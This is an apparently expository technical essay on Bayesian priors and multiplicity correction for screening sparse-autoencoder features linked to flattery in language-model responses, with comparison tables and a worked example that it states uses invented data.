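Later authors credit Wilson and colleagues with the beta-binomial(1, λm) prior. All features share one inclusion probability p, drawn from a Beta(1, λm) distribution whose mean shrinks as the number of screened features m grows. The expected number of relevant features therefore stays near 1/λ. When m is large, having k + 1 relevant features is about 1/(1 + λ) times as probable as having k. With λ = 1, the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 relevant features are about 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

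The matryoshka doll prior requires every candidate model to have η times the total probability of all the larger models that contain it, instead of using a distribution for p. (It is unrelated to Matryoshka SAEs, a type of sparse autoencoder.) With two features and η = 1, suppose M_AB has one unit of probability. M_A and M_B are each contained only in M_AB, so they get one unit each. M₀ is contained in all three, so it gets three. Dividing by the total of six gives M₀ a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. With the invented Bayes factors used earlier, the PIP of A is 0.83 and that of B is 0.45, compared with 0.89 and 0.61 under beta-binomial(1,1).

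Womack and colleagues prove that as m grows, the number of included features approaches a Poisson distribution with mean θ = log(1 + 1/η). They recommend setting either η or θ to 1. A later version of the prior uses a constant ω, so the number of included features exactly follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1/ω, cut off at m.

Two of the same statisticians, Womack and Taylor-Rodríguez, added two priors modelled on Holm's procedure in *Bayesian Multiplicity Correction in the Probabilistic Forward Stepwise Framework* (2026). Holm's procedure tests hypotheses in order of their p-values and at each step divides its error allowance α equally among those that remain. Their "path" prior builds a candidate model in the same way. It starts with no features, and at each step it either adds one of the remaining features at random, with probability α, or stops. The probability that a model has k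 features is therefore (1 − α)αᵏ, which behaves like beta-binomial(1, λm) in large screens.

But the same k features can be added in k! different orders, all of which produce the same model. The "subset" prior corrects for this by making each further addition less likely. In the tested version, a model with k features gains another with probability 1/(k + 2), so the probability of large models falls about as fast as under a Poisson distribution.

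A milder alternative is the harmonic prior, which makes the total probability of models with k features proportional to 1/(k + 1). Berger, García-Donato and colleagues (2026) compare it with seven other priors in *Objective Model Prior Probabilities in Variable Selection*. The table gives the penalties for a screen of 32,768 features as the odds against adding one particular feature, named in advance, to a model that already contains 0, 9 or 99 others.

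| Prior (m = 32,768) | Probability that no feature matters | Odds against the first | Odds against the tenth | Odds against the hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial(1,1) | 0.00003 | 32,768 | 3,276 | 327 |
| Harmonic | 0.09 | 65,536 | 3,603 | 330 |
| Beta-binomial(1,m) | 0.50 | 65,535 | 6,553 | 654 |
| Path Holm, α = 0.5 | 0.50 | 65,536 | 6,552 | 653 |
| Matryoshka doll, ω = 1 | 0.37 | 32,768 | 32,759 | 32,669 |
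| Subset Holm, as tested | 0.50 | 49,152 | 35,737 | 32,992 |
| Beta-binomial(1,m²) | 0.99997 | 1.07 billion | 107 million | 10.7 million |

Apart from the one in the extreme last row, the priors require nearly the same evidence for the first feature. They differ on whether finding 99 relevant features should make a hundredth more believable. Under the beta-binomial priors, those findings are evidence that relevant features are common, which reduces the evidence needed for the hundredth a hundredfold. The matryoshka doll and subset Holm priors reduce it at most slightly. Ghosh shows that including each feature independently with probability θ/m gives the same size distribution as the matryoshka doll prior in the limit and, in simulations, nearly the same results, so earlier findings have little effect under that prior. With θ = 1, using it is close to assuming beforehand that about one feature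 matters.

Womack and colleagues object to setting θ to the number of features expected to matter. With 1,000 candidates and about ten expected to matter, an analyst might set θ = 10. After finding the ten, they would have a prior that favours adding false ones, and would need 100 times as much data to reject a single false feature as easily as with θ = 1. Womack and colleagues ask users to treat θ only as the combined prior weight of all models with one more feature, relative to the current model.

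### Finding the exact model

The argument for strict priors is based on that relative weight. Data quickly rule out a model that lacks a real feature, but only slowly rule out one that contains every real feature plus a useless one. The Bayes factor against a single model of the second kind grows in proportion to √n, and a large screen has thousands of such models. Their combined prior weight is k + 1 times that of the true model with k features under beta-binomial(1,1), about (k + 1)/2 times under beta-binomial(1,m), and equal to it under the matryoshka doll prior with ω = 1.

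Suppose there are 19 relevant features and 400 prompts, irrelevant features leave the fit unchanged, and the data have excluded every model that lacks a relevant feature. The true model then has a posterior probability of 0.36 under the beta-binomial(1,1) prior (assuming a limit on model size), 0.60 under the beta-binomial(1,m) prior and 0.95 under the matryoshka doll prior. In practice, irrelevant features would improve the fit slightly by chance, which would lower all three probabilities.

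Womack and Taylor-Rodríguez found the same order of priors in two sets of simulations, each with 100 repetitions per setting. The first had 200 observations, between 100 and 300 independent variables, and 5, 10 or 15 real effects. The second had 125, 250 or 500 observations, twice as many variables, and one real effect for every 25 variables. The signal was strong, with the real effects explaining at least 80 per cent of the variation. Beta-binomial(1,1) and the harmonic prior spread the posterior over the most models. Beta-binomial(1,m) and path Holm did better, but only the matryoshka doll and subset Holm priors concentrated the posterior on the true model.

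An earlier simulation by Womack and colleagues, with five real effects among 20 to 100 variables, puts numbers on the differences.

| Prior | Mean posterior probability of the true model | Mean number of models holding 95% of the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial(1,1) | 0.17 | 7,704 |
| Beta-binomial(1,m) | 0.33 | 732 |
| Matryoshka doll, θ = 1 | 0.45 | 52 |
| Beta-binomial(1,m²) | 0.41 | 3.2 |

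The last row shows the risk of an extremely strict correction. Under the beta-binomial(1,m²) prior, the most probable model had an average probability of 0.77, but the true model averaged only 0.41, so a wrong model often received high probability.

These results matter less for a feature screen, which needs a reliable list of features, than for a researcher who wants the whole explanation at once. In the example with 19 relevant features, beta-binomial(1,1) leaves most of the posterior on wrong models, but those models contain different useless features. Any one useless feature therefore has a PIP of about 0.00003, and a researcher who reports features with a PIP of at least one half would report the correct 19. The true model's posterior probability is thus a harsh measure for a screen.

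The 2026 simulations also concentrate on cases that are hard for beta-binomial(1,1). Rossell shows that this prior does discard models with useless extra variables as the data grow, if the number of candidates grows no faster than a power of n and the number of real effects stays well below √n. The second set of simulations had 10, 20 and 40 real effects, while √n was about 11, 16 and 22, so both sides' theory predicts trouble there. With 400 prompts, the number of relevant features would have to stay well below 20.

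### The objection to strict priors

Berger and colleagues, one of whom helped popularize the beta-binomial(1,1) prior, call it untenable because it gives the model with every variable as much prior probability as the model with none. In a study of childhood obesity with 591 observations and 47 possible factors, it made the model with all 47 the most probable. They consider this scientifically implausible and blame the prior, which gives that single model 1/48 of the total prior probability.

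They want a default that includes the parsimony an analysis needs and as little more as possible, though they admit this standard is vague. Beta-binomial(1,m) fails it because the expected inclusion probability falls as fast as 1/m, which forces the analysis towards very small models. The matryoshka doll also fails, because its probabilities fall about as fast as 1/k!. The prior probability of ten or more relevant features is about 1 in 1,000 under beta-binomial(1,m) and about 1 in 9 million under the matryoshka doll with ω = 1. Few interpretability researchers could justify either figure from what they know about networks.

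Womack and Taylor-Rodríguez reply that a prior is objective if it follows from a general rule, and that correcting for multiplicity is such a rule. This is a fair defence of how they derived their priors, but it does not make 1 in 9 million a sensible prior probability for flattery.

The replacement priors that Berger and colleagues favour are less suited to an SAE screen than to the obesity study. In March 2026 they saw a case for four priors: the harmonic prior, Beta(1,2), a uniform distribution for p between 0 and 1/2, and a hierarchical version of the Beta prior. With 32,768 features, the expected number that matter under Beta(1,2) is still about 10,900. Their discussion of inclusion probabilities is more useful. They argue that if scientists add only variables of real interest, a longer list is no reason to doubt each one more, but if the list contains a lot of "junk", the inclusion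 probability should fall as the list grows. An SAE dictionary is much closer to the second case when the behaviour is flattery, because it includes features for things like Arabic text and the Byzantine Empire. They call the harmonic prior the clear choice for that case, though it also made the 47-factor model the most probable.

The obesity study also suggests that the choice of prior matters less for PIPs than for the most probable model. The most probable model had between 8 and 47 factors, depending on the prior. The number of factors with a PIP above one half was between 14 and 16 under seven of the eight priors, and 10 under the strictest. The beta-binomial(1,1) prior can be severe in a large screen when the signal is clear. In a study of 4,088 genes that Berger and colleagues cite, it gave one gene a PIP of 0.97 and 97 per cent of the genes a PIP below 0.005.

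A stricter correction reduces power, the chance of detecting a real effect. Rossell's examples have only 5, 10 or 20 real effects, which should suit a strict prior, yet the priors with the best large-sample guarantees lost substantial power. A Beta-binomial(1,1) prior, paired with a coefficient prior that puts little probability near zero, gave a better balance of detections and errors.

In December 2025, Ghosh reached a similar conclusion for yes/no outcomes by comparing seven priors in logistic regressions with 10 or 15 variables. When two variables mattered, the stricter priors gave more accurate PIPs because they included fewer irrelevant variables. When seven mattered, the order largely reversed: beta-binomial(1,m²) did worst, and the uniform prior over subsets was among the best. The matryoshka doll prior was in between in both cases. Each setting had only 25 simulated data sets, and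 Ghosh leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger numbers of variables.

### One feature, dozens or hundreds

A researcher who expects at most one relevant feature has good reason to choose beta-binomial(1,m) or the matryoshka doll. Both keep substantial probability on the null and give negligible weight to models that fit perfectly by construction. They also lose almost no power. With 400 prompts, a lone feature's estimated effect must be about 5.2 standard errors from zero to overtake the null under the matryoshka doll or a size-limited beta-binomial(1,1), compared with about 5.3 under beta-binomial(1,m) and 6.9 under beta-binomial(1,m²).

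If dozens of features are plausible, adjusting λ is better than using a default. Setting λ = 1/50 gives an expected model size of about 50 features and a 2 per cent prior probability for the null model. The prior odds against adding a particular feature to a model that already has 99 are then 333 to 1, almost the same as under beta-binomial(1,1), but models with 399 or more features have a combined prior probability of only about 0.0004. The harmonic prior suits a researcher who has no idea how many features to expect, because half its weight lies on models with 135 features or fewer. With 400 prompts, however, it still needs a size limit.

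Finding hundreds of relevant features takes thousands of prompts, and at that scale the matryoshka doll prior's constant penalty makes weaker real features harder to find. With 4,000 prompts and 99 real features already in the model, the estimated effect of a hundredth must be about 4.5 standard errors from zero under beta-binomial(1,1) and 5.4 under the matryoshka doll. If the remaining features were independent noise, an average of 0.3 of them would pass the lower threshold and 0.002 the higher one. A real feature whose true effect is five standard errors would pass the lower threshold about 71 per cent of the time and the higher one about 35 per cent. Someone compiling a list of a hundred features would probably accept the extra risk of a false entry to double the chance of finding the weaker real ones, but someone whose conclusion depends on every entry being correct would not.

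## What shrinkage priors on coefficients add

The model prior describes how many features a researcher expects to matter, and the coefficient prior describes how large their effects are likely to be. The coefficient prior can correct exaggerated effect estimates for selected features. However, it also enters every Bayes factor, so a careless choice can strengthen or weaken the multiplicity correction without the researcher noticing.

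### Why selected effects look too large

Suppose a feature's true coefficient is three standard errors from zero. If the researcher reports it only when its estimate exceeds 1.96 standard errors, the reported estimates average 3.3 standard errors, about 9 per cent too high. In a screen of 32,768 features with 400 prompts, the threshold under a size-limited beta-binomial(1,1) prior was about 5.2 standard errors. At that threshold, the feature passes about one time in 70, and its estimate then averages 5.6 standard errors, 85 per cent too high. A stricter threshold removes more false features but exaggerates the weaker real ones more.

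Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, call an error in the size of an effect a type M (magnitude) error. A type S error is a wrong sign, such as reporting that a feature promotes flattery when it suppresses it. They note that noisy studies are especially likely to produce large estimates, because noise alone can push an estimate far from zero.

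Shrinkage counters the exaggeration by using what the other features reveal about the likely size of an effect. Take 100 unrelated features whose true coefficients follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05, and suppose each estimate has a standard error of 0.05. The best guess for each coefficient is then

estimate × 0.05²/(0.05² + 0.05²) = estimate/2

The largest of the 100 estimates will typically be about 0.19, and its true coefficient will average about 0.095. The researcher needs no further adjustment for having picked the largest, because the true coefficients of all features with an estimate of 0.19 average 0.095, whether or not the estimate was the largest in its screen. This holds only if the prior matches the real spread of effects.

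A normal prior shrinks every estimate by the same proportion, so one that halves small estimates also halves a large, clear effect. Statisticians screen with priors that shrink small and large estimates by different proportions.

### The g-prior and the one-feature Bayes factor

The g-prior, which the earlier calculations used, gives the coefficients in a candidate model the distribution

β ~ N(0, gσ²(XᵀX)⁻¹)

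where σ² is the noise variance and X holds the activations of the included features. Since σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹ is the sampling variance of the least-squares estimates, g is the ratio of prior variance to sampling variance. The usual choice is g = n, which gives the prior about as much information as one prompt would.

For a single feature whose correlation with the score is r, the Bayes factor against the model with no features has a closed form, the one-feature case of a formula in *Bayes Factor Consistency for Unbalanced ANOVA Models* (2012):

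BF = (1 + g)^((n−2)/2) / (1 + g(1 − r²))^((n−1)/2)

With 400 prompts and g = 400, a correlation of 0.1 gives a Bayes factor of 0.37, which is mild evidence against the feature. A correlation of 0.2 gives 168, one of 0.25 gives about 19,000, and one of 0.3 gives about 7 million. Overcoming prior odds of 32,768 to 1 requires a correlation of about 0.255.

Within a candidate model, the g-prior multiplies the least-squares estimates by g/(1 + g), or 400/401 here, so it barely shrinks them. Nearly all the shrinkage comes from averaging over candidate models. If a feature has a PIP of 0.6 and an estimate of 0.25 whenever it is included, its averaged coefficient is 0.15, because its coefficient is zero in the models that exclude it. A researcher who selects the feature and then reports 0.25 leaves out this shrinkage.

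### Why a very wide prior favours the null

It is tempting to choose a huge g in order to "let the data speak". Keep the correlation at 0.2 and the number of prompts at 400, and change only g:

| g | Typical effect the prior expects, in noise standard deviations | Bayes factor for the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 168 |
| 1 million | 50 | 3.4 |
| 100 million | 500 | 0.34 |

The middle column gives the change in the score when the feature's activation rises by one standard deviation. In the last row, the prior puts nearly all its weight on implausibly large effects, and the penalty for such a vague prior is large enough to favour the null. *Posterior Model Consistency in Variable Selection as the Model Dimension Grows* (2015) calls this the Lindley–Bartlett paradox. For large g, the Bayes factor falls in proportion to 1/√g, so multiplying the prior variance by 10,000 has the same effect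 as multiplying the prior odds against the feature by 100.

The width can therefore act as a second multiplicity correction, and some statisticians use it deliberately. Narisetty and He (2014), in *Bayesian variable selection with shrinking and diffusing priors*, let the prior variance of non-zero coefficients grow slightly faster than m² and set the inclusion probability in proportion to 1/m. They prove that the posterior probability of the true model then approaches one, even when the number of variables grows almost exponentially with the number of observations. In a screen of 32,768 features, the two penalties together amount to odds of roughly m², or a billion to one, against a useless feature. A researcher who has already chosen a strict model prior can penalize features more than intended by also using a very wide coefficient prior.

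A fixed g has a different defect in small samples. As r approaches 1, the Bayes factor approaches a finite limit, (1 + g)^((n−2)/2), which statisticians call the information paradox. With ten prompts and g = 10, the limit is 11⁴ = 14,641, so even a feature that predicts the score perfectly could not overcome odds of 32,768 to 1 against it. With 400 prompts and g = 400, the limit has more than 500 digits and is too large to matter.

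The Zellner–Siow prior removes the paradox by treating g as unknown. *Consistency of Bayes factors for linear models* (2025) gives the resulting Bayes factor, which for one feature is an average of the closed form over g:

BF_ZS = √(n/2π) ∫₀^∞ BF(g) g^(−3/2) e^(−n/2g) dg

This makes the prior on the coefficient a Cauchy distribution, which resembles a normal in the middle but has much heavier tails. The integral has no closed form, but Scott and Berger note a good closed-form approximation. For a correlation of 0.2 with 400 prompts, the Bayes factor is about 130 instead of 168, so the choice makes little difference in the ordinary case.

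The Zellner–Siow prior still uses one g for all coefficients in a candidate model, so strong features can hide weak ones. If one feature has a very large effect, the data favour a large g, which makes the prior too wide for features with small effects. *Dirichlet process mixtures of block g priors for model selection and prediction* (2024) calls the result a "conditional Lindley paradox", in which the Bayes factor puts too much weight on the smaller model, whichever model generated the data. In a flattery screen, a feature for explicit praise could make a subtler feature look irrelevant.

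### Spike-and-slab and horseshoe

The spike-and-slab prior gives each coefficient its own indicator, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise:

βⱼ ~ N(0, c²) if the indicator is 1 (the slab)

βⱼ ~ N(0, ε²) if the indicator is 0 (the spike)

The slab is wide and the spike is very narrow. If ε = 0, the spike is a point mass at zero, and the prior is equivalent to variable selection over the 2ᵐ candidate models with inclusion probability p.

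Some analysts prefer a spike with a small positive width because it makes computation easier. Narisetty and He show that this width cannot stay fixed as the data grow. With fixed widths and p = 0.5, a feature whose true coefficient equals the width of the spike stays unselected no matter how many prompts the researcher collects, because that coefficient is more likely under the spike than under the slab.

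Searching over combinations of indicators is slow, and the horseshoe prior avoids it by giving every coefficient a continuous scale of its own:

βⱼ ~ N(0, τ²λⱼ²), λⱼ ~ half-Cauchy(0, 1)

The global scale τ pulls all the coefficients towards zero. Each local scale λⱼ is usually near 1 but exceeds 10 about 6 per cent of the time, which lets a few coefficients escape. Piironen and Vehtari (2017), in *Sparsity information and regularization in the horseshoe and other shrinkage priors*, express the outcome as a shrinkage factor κⱼ. For uncorrelated features with unit variance,

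shrunken estimate = (1 − κⱼ) × least-squares estimate, κⱼ = 1/(1 + nτ²λⱼ²/σ²)

κⱼ ranges from 0, which leaves the effect unchanged, to 1, which removes it entirely. When τ√n/σ = 1, the prior density of κⱼ is high near 0 and 1 and low in between, a horseshoe shape that gives the prior its name.

The table compares the priors on independent features in a screen with 400 prompts, where the researcher expects five of 32,768 features to matter. The spike-and-slab has p = 5/32,768, an exact-zero spike and a slab with g = 400, and the horseshoe has the matching global scale. The normal prior used here halves every estimate. All values are in standard errors.

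| Estimate | Normal prior | Spike-and-slab | Horseshoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 7.7 |

Both screening priors shrink an estimate of four standard errors almost to zero and leave an estimate of eight nearly unchanged. The largest estimate among 32,768 noise features could easily reach four. *The Horseshoe Estimator* (2014) reports that the hardest effects to recover are those near the "universal threshold" of √(2 ln m) standard errors, where m is the number of features. For 32,768 features, the threshold is about 4.6.

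The regularised horseshoe, which Piironen and Vehtari introduced, also limits the largest coefficients. It replaces λⱼ² with

λ̃ⱼ² = c²λⱼ²/(c² + τ²λⱼ²)

The regularized horseshoe prior behaves like the ordinary horseshoe for small coefficients and like a Gaussian slab with variance c² for large ones. "Sparsity information and regularization in the horseshoe and other shrinkage priors" recommends giving c² its own prior instead of fixing it.

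### Setting the global scale

The global scale does for the horseshoe what the inclusion probability does for the spike-and-slab. Piironen and Vehtari define the effective number of non-zero coefficients as the sum of 1 − κⱼ over all features. If the researcher expects about k₀ relevant features, setting the prior mean of this sum to k₀ gives

τ₀ = k₀/(m − k₀) × σ/√n

For k₀ = 5, m = 32,768 and n = 400, τ₀ is about 0.0000076σ. A common default is a half-Cauchy prior on τ with scale σ. At τ = σ, the expected effective number of relevant features under the horseshoe is 31,208 out of 32,768, which is a worse starting point for a flattery screen than the uniform prior over subsets.

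The formula corrects for multiplicity because τ₀ shrinks as m grows if k₀ stays fixed. The factor k₀/(m − k₀) is the prior odds of inclusion in a spike-and-slab with p = k₀/m, so using the horseshoe with τ = τ₀ is close to fixing p by hand. *Identifying treatment effect heterogeneity in dose-finding trials using Bayesian hierarchical models* (2018) uses the same correspondence to choose the horseshoe's scale, by simulating from the prior and matching the draws to a spike-and-slab with the desired inclusion probability.

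Piironen and Vehtari recommend a half-Cauchy prior on τ with scale τ₀, which lets the data revise the guess much as the beta-binomial prior does. In the example, the expected number of relevant features then has a prior median of about five and a 0.8 per cent probability of exceeding 400, the number of prompts. Under beta-binomial(1,1) without a size limit, that probability is almost 99 per cent. A point estimate of τ can collapse to zero, as the empirical-Bayes estimate of p can, so Piironen and Vehtari average over τ.

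They tested these choices on four cancer data sets with 1,536 to 7,129 gene measurements from 54 to 102 patients, proportions similar to those of an SAE screen. In the ovarian data, the posterior for τ under the default prior was almost the same as the prior. The data contained so little information about sparsity that the supposedly neutral default largely determined the answer. In all four data sets, the original horseshoe predicted better with any guess for k₀ between 1 and the number of patients than with the default prior. Even a rough idea of how many features matter is therefore worth using.

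The computation is slow. Fitting the two largest data sets took 30 to 60 minutes each, whereas the lasso, a standard non-Bayesian method that sets weak coefficients to zero, took less than a second. Variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior instead of sampling from it, ran 7 to 30 times faster than sampling in the simulations of *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025), but its prediction errors were 3 to 90 per cent higher. On some real data sets, its error was more than a hundred times that of sampling.

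### Does shrinkage make other corrections unnecessary?

Gelman and colleagues argue that a hierarchical model usually makes a separate multiplicity correction unnecessary. In their view, researchers should not test whether an effect is exactly zero, because it hardly ever is, and false positives arise from analysing each effect in isolation. A hierarchical model treats the effects as draws from a common distribution. This moves the estimates towards each other, whereas Bonferroni's method leaves them unchanged and widens their intervals. If the standard error is twice the standard deviation of the true effects, the z-score of a difference between two groups falls to 45 per cent of its original value.

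They support this with simulations based on eight American schools that tested a coaching programme for a university entrance exam. The true effects had a standard deviation of 5 points and the estimates had standard errors of 9 to 18. In each of 1,000 simulations, they compared every pair of schools.

| | Standard analysis | Hierarchical analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons declared significant | 7% | 0.5% |
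| Of those, share with the correct sign | 63% | 89% |
| Simulations with at least one significant comparison | 47% | 5% |

When the spread of the true effects was doubled, the standard analysis found 12 per cent of comparisons significant and got the sign right in 86 per cent of those. The hierarchical analysis found only 3 per cent significant but got the sign right in 96 per cent of them. Shrinkage acted as an implicit multiplicity correction and, like other corrections, reduced the number of claims.

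An SAE screen differs from this setting because most of its effects are negligible and a few may be large. Suppose five features have a true coefficient of 0.3, the other 32,763 have a true coefficient of zero, and the standard error is 0.05. A normal distribution fitted to all the effects would have a variance of about 0.000014 and would shrink an estimate of 0.3 to about 0.0016. The hierarchical model would therefore prevent false positives but also shrink the real effects almost to zero. Gelman and colleagues allow that exact zeros can make sense in genetics, where researchers look for some real effects among many null ones, and feature screens resemble genetics studies more than studies of schools. The effects can still share a common distribution, but it needs a concentration near zero and heavy tails, as the spike-and-slab and the horseshoe have.

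Their doubt about exact zeros still applies in large samples. Few SAE features can be completely unrelated to flattery, so with millions of prompts almost any feature might get a high PIP. The size of the coefficient would then be more informative than the probability that it differs from zero.

### Choosing features after shrinkage

The horseshoe never sets a coefficient exactly to zero, so after fitting it the researcher has 32,768 nonzero coefficients and still needs a rule for deciding which features to report. Piironen, Paasiniemi and Vehtari (2018) point out in *Projective Inference in High-dimensional Problems* that the spike-and-slab also needs such a rule, because it only gives each feature a probability of inclusion.

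The usual rule for the horseshoe selects a feature when 1 − κⱼ, used as a substitute for the PIP, exceeds one half. *Variable Selection Using Shrinkage Priors* (Li and Pati, 2015) calls the rule's performance excellent in simulations with 300 or 800 variables, even when two pairs of variables had correlations above 0.99. But *Robust Bayesian high-dimensional variable selection and inference with the horseshoe family* (Fan, Subedi and colleagues, 2025) warns, citing Piironen and Vehtari, that the rule fails when many features are correlated. It also regards the cut-off as a matter of judgement.

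Piironen, Paasiniemi and Vehtari demonstrate the cause in a simulation with 50 observations. Half of the features were relevant, each with a correlation of about 0.63 with the outcome and 0.8 with the other relevant features. They kept the outcome and the first two relevant features the same and increased the total number of features from 4 to 10 to 50. With four features and a normal prior, the analysis clearly detected both relevant ones. With 50, the coefficient of every relevant feature was statistically indistinguishable from zero under both the normal prior and the regularised horseshoe. Under the spike-and-slab, only one of the 25 relevant features had a PIP above one half, and only slightly. In about half of the repeated data sets with 50 features, the spike-and-slab found no relevant features.

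Any one relevant feature had become unnecessary because the others could replace it. This result was correct, but a researcher who applied the cut-off would wrongly conclude that none of the listed features predicted the outcome. This failure is a serious concern for SAE dictionaries, where near-duplicate features are common.

Other rules avoid a fixed cut-off:

- Li and Pati divide the coefficients into a small and a large cluster in each posterior sample, take the most common size of the large cluster, and select that many features with the largest median coefficients.
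- Ray and Bhattacharya (2018), in *Signal Adaptive Variable Selector for the Horseshoe Prior*, apply an automatic rule to the shrunken estimates and ran it on a genetic data set with more than 20,000 variables.
- Piironen, Paasiniemi and Vehtari first fit all the features for the best prediction, then treat the predictions as the data and look for the smallest subset that reproduces them.

Projection, the last method, suits a researcher who wants a compact explanation. It isn't designed to find every relevant feature, and Piironen, Paasiniemi and Vehtari recommend other methods for that. A researcher who used projection to list all the features linked to flattery could end up with only one feature from each correlated group.

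### What SAE activations do to these priors

The simulations above mostly use variables with bell-shaped distributions. SAE activations are mostly zero, with occasional large values, and their scales differ across features. There appear to be no published tests of these priors on such data, but worked examples show where problems are likely.

Unequal scales are the simplest problem. The horseshoe's shrinkage depends on each feature's variance, so unless the researcher rescales the activations, the prior favours features whose activations vary more. The usual remedy is to divide each feature's activations by their standard deviation, and the g-prior does the equivalent automatically. Features that are never active on the researcher's prompts have a standard deviation of zero, so they can't be rescaled this way. The researcher can drop them without looking at the behaviour scores, and the correction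 under beta-binomial(1,1) can then use the number of remaining features.

Giving all rescaled coefficients the same prior implies that rare features have larger effects when they are on. A feature that is on for four of 400 prompts, always at the same strength, has a standard deviation of about a tenth of that strength. Turning it on is therefore a change of ten standard deviations, compared with two for a feature that is on for half the prompts, so the prior implies an effect five times as large for the rare feature. The rare feature also needs a larger effect to be detected. To reach a correlation of 0.255, it must raise the score by about 2.7 noise standard deviations, whereas the common feature needs to raise it by only about 0.5. A screen with 400 prompts will therefore miss most rare features with moderate effects under any reasonable prior.

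The long tails of the activations create a different problem. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on one prompt, 1 on three others and 0 on the remaining 396. The strongest prompt accounts for about 97 per cent of the feature's squared variation, so that prompt's score almost entirely determines the estimated coefficient. If the score is unusual for an unrelated reason, the feature can look important. Shrinkage priors don't protect against this, because the standard error is calculated as if the noise were normal and that one score were reliable. Taking logarithms of the activations or recording only whether the feature was active would reduce the prompt's influence.

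Rare features cause the most trouble when the behaviour is a yes/no label. Suppose half of the 400 responses are flattering, and a feature is active on only four prompts, all of which got flattering responses. In a logistic regression, a larger coefficient always fits these four prompts slightly better, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. A noise feature active on four prompts has a 1 in 16 chance of showing the same pattern, so about 190 of 3,000 such features would show it by chance.

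The original horseshoe works badly when a feature separates the two classes perfectly. Beyond a certain size, larger coefficients all fit the data about equally well, and the prior's Cauchy tails are so heavy that the posterior mean does not exist. Piironen and Vehtari simulated 30 observations with two relevant and 98 irrelevant features, one of which separated the classes perfectly. The original horseshoe produced almost 200 warnings of unreliable sampling. The regularised horseshoe kept the coefficients to sensible sizes and shrank the irrelevant ones just as well.

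Its slab can be too wide for rare features, however. One slab in that simulation had a scale of 2 per standard deviation, which is a sensible limit for ordinary variables. For the feature that is active on four of 400 prompts, it would permit a change of 20 in the log-odds of flattery, which multiplies the odds by almost 500 million. Setting the limit per activation instead of per standard deviation would avoid this.

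Bayes factors are less sensitive to these chance matches. If half the responses are flattering, each prompt on which the feature is active can at most double the probability of the observed labels, so four prompts give a Bayes factor of no more than about 16. Overcoming odds of 32,768 to 1 would take at least 15 active prompts, all with flattering responses. If only one response in ten is flattering, each such prompt can multiply the probability by up to ten, and at least five are needed.

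## A screen of 32,768 features worked through

This example screens 32,768 features across 4,096 prompts, the same dimensions as the study by Enkhbayar. The behaviour score is a continuous rating of how flattering each response is. The data are invented, and the figures below come from calculation, not from an experiment.

To keep the arithmetic short, this example assumes that the prompts are independent, the noise level is known, and the features are uncorrelated and on a common scale. The features cannot all be exactly uncorrelated when they outnumber the prompts, but chance correlations between independent features would mostly stay below 0.03.

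### How much evidence a feature needs

Let z be a feature's estimated coefficient divided by its standard error. With known noise and a g-prior, the one-feature Bayes factor takes a simpler form than before, which Barbieri, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables*, derive:

BF = (1 + g)^(−1/2) × exp[gz²/(2(1 + g))]

With g = n = 4,096, the Bayes factor is very close to exp(z²/2)/64, where the 64 is the penalty for an extra coefficient. Under each model prior, the threshold for z is the value at which this Bayes factor equals the prior odds against the feature.

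| Rule | Prior odds against the feature | Standard errors needed | Correlation needed | Noise features expected to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subsets equal | 1 | 2.88 | 0.045 | 128 |
| Beta-binomial(1,1), first feature | 32,768 | 5.40 | 0.084 | 0.002 |
| Beta-binomial(1,1), 100 features already in | 323 | 4.46 | 0.070 | 0.27 |
| Bonferroni at 0.05 | – | 4.81 | 0.075 | 0.05 |

Treating the noise as unknown would change the 5.40 by only about 0.01. Because the noise is known, models with thousands of features are heavily penalized even when they fit every score perfectly, so this example needs no limit on model size.

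Without a correction, about 128 noise features pass. Under the beta-binomial(1,1) prior, a screen of pure noise would produce a false finding about once in 450 repetitions, compared with about once in 20 for Bonferroni, so the first feature faces a stricter test than Bonferroni's. A lone feature that only just passes Bonferroni has a Bayes factor of about 1,630. With prior odds of 32,768 to 1 against it, its posterior probability is about 5 per cent.

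Part of this severity comes from the coefficient prior. Setting g = n means assuming that real effects are about as large as the noise, which would put a typical real feature some 64 standard errors from zero, so an estimate of 4.8 standard errors is surprising even if the feature matters. A researcher who expected much smaller effects could set g = 100, which corresponds to typical effects of about 0.16 noise standard deviations and would lower the threshold from 5.40 to about 5.1.

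The Bonferroni threshold stays at 4.81 whatever else the screen finds, while the beta-binomial threshold falls as well-supported features accumulate. With 10 features already in the model it is 4.93, with 100 it is 4.46, and with 1,000 it is 3.90. It drops below Bonferroni's once 20 features are in. (For these later features, z measures what the feature adds to the ones already included.)

The lower threshold is justified only if the first 100 features really predict flattery. Suppose instead that the most flattering responses all came from prompts written with one template. Features that respond to the template's wording would enter the model with strong support, and the threshold would fall for every other feature.

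### From probabilities to a reported list

Suppose six features lie more than seven standard errors from zero, another five lie between 4.5 and 5.6, and no other feature exceeds 4.2.

| Standard errors from zero | Bayes factor | PIP, all subsets equal | PIP, beta-binomial(1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 7 (six features) | over 670 million | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 5.6 | 100,000 | above 0.999 | 0.96 |
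| 5.3 | 20,000 | above 0.999 | 0.84 |
| 5.1 | 6,900 | above 0.999 | 0.66 |
| 4.9 | 2,500 | above 0.999 | 0.43 |
| 4.5 | 390 | 0.997 | 0.11 |

To get the last column, we sum over the 32 candidate models that contain the six strong features and any subset of the other five. Including the remaining 32,757 features would raise each PIP by less than 0.02. The features at 5.3 and 5.1 would have failed as lone candidates, but they get PIPs above one half because the stronger features lower the threshold to about 5.0.

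The usual cut-off of one half, known as the median-probability rule, selects nine features here. Barbieri and Berger showed that, for uncorrelated variables, this rule picks the best single model for prediction. It also takes little computation, as Barbieri and colleagues point out, because the researcher needs only one probability per feature and does not have to find the most probable of 2ᵐ models. Near-duplicate features can split their probability so that each falls below one half and the rule selects none of them. Credible sets address this by reporting such features as a group.

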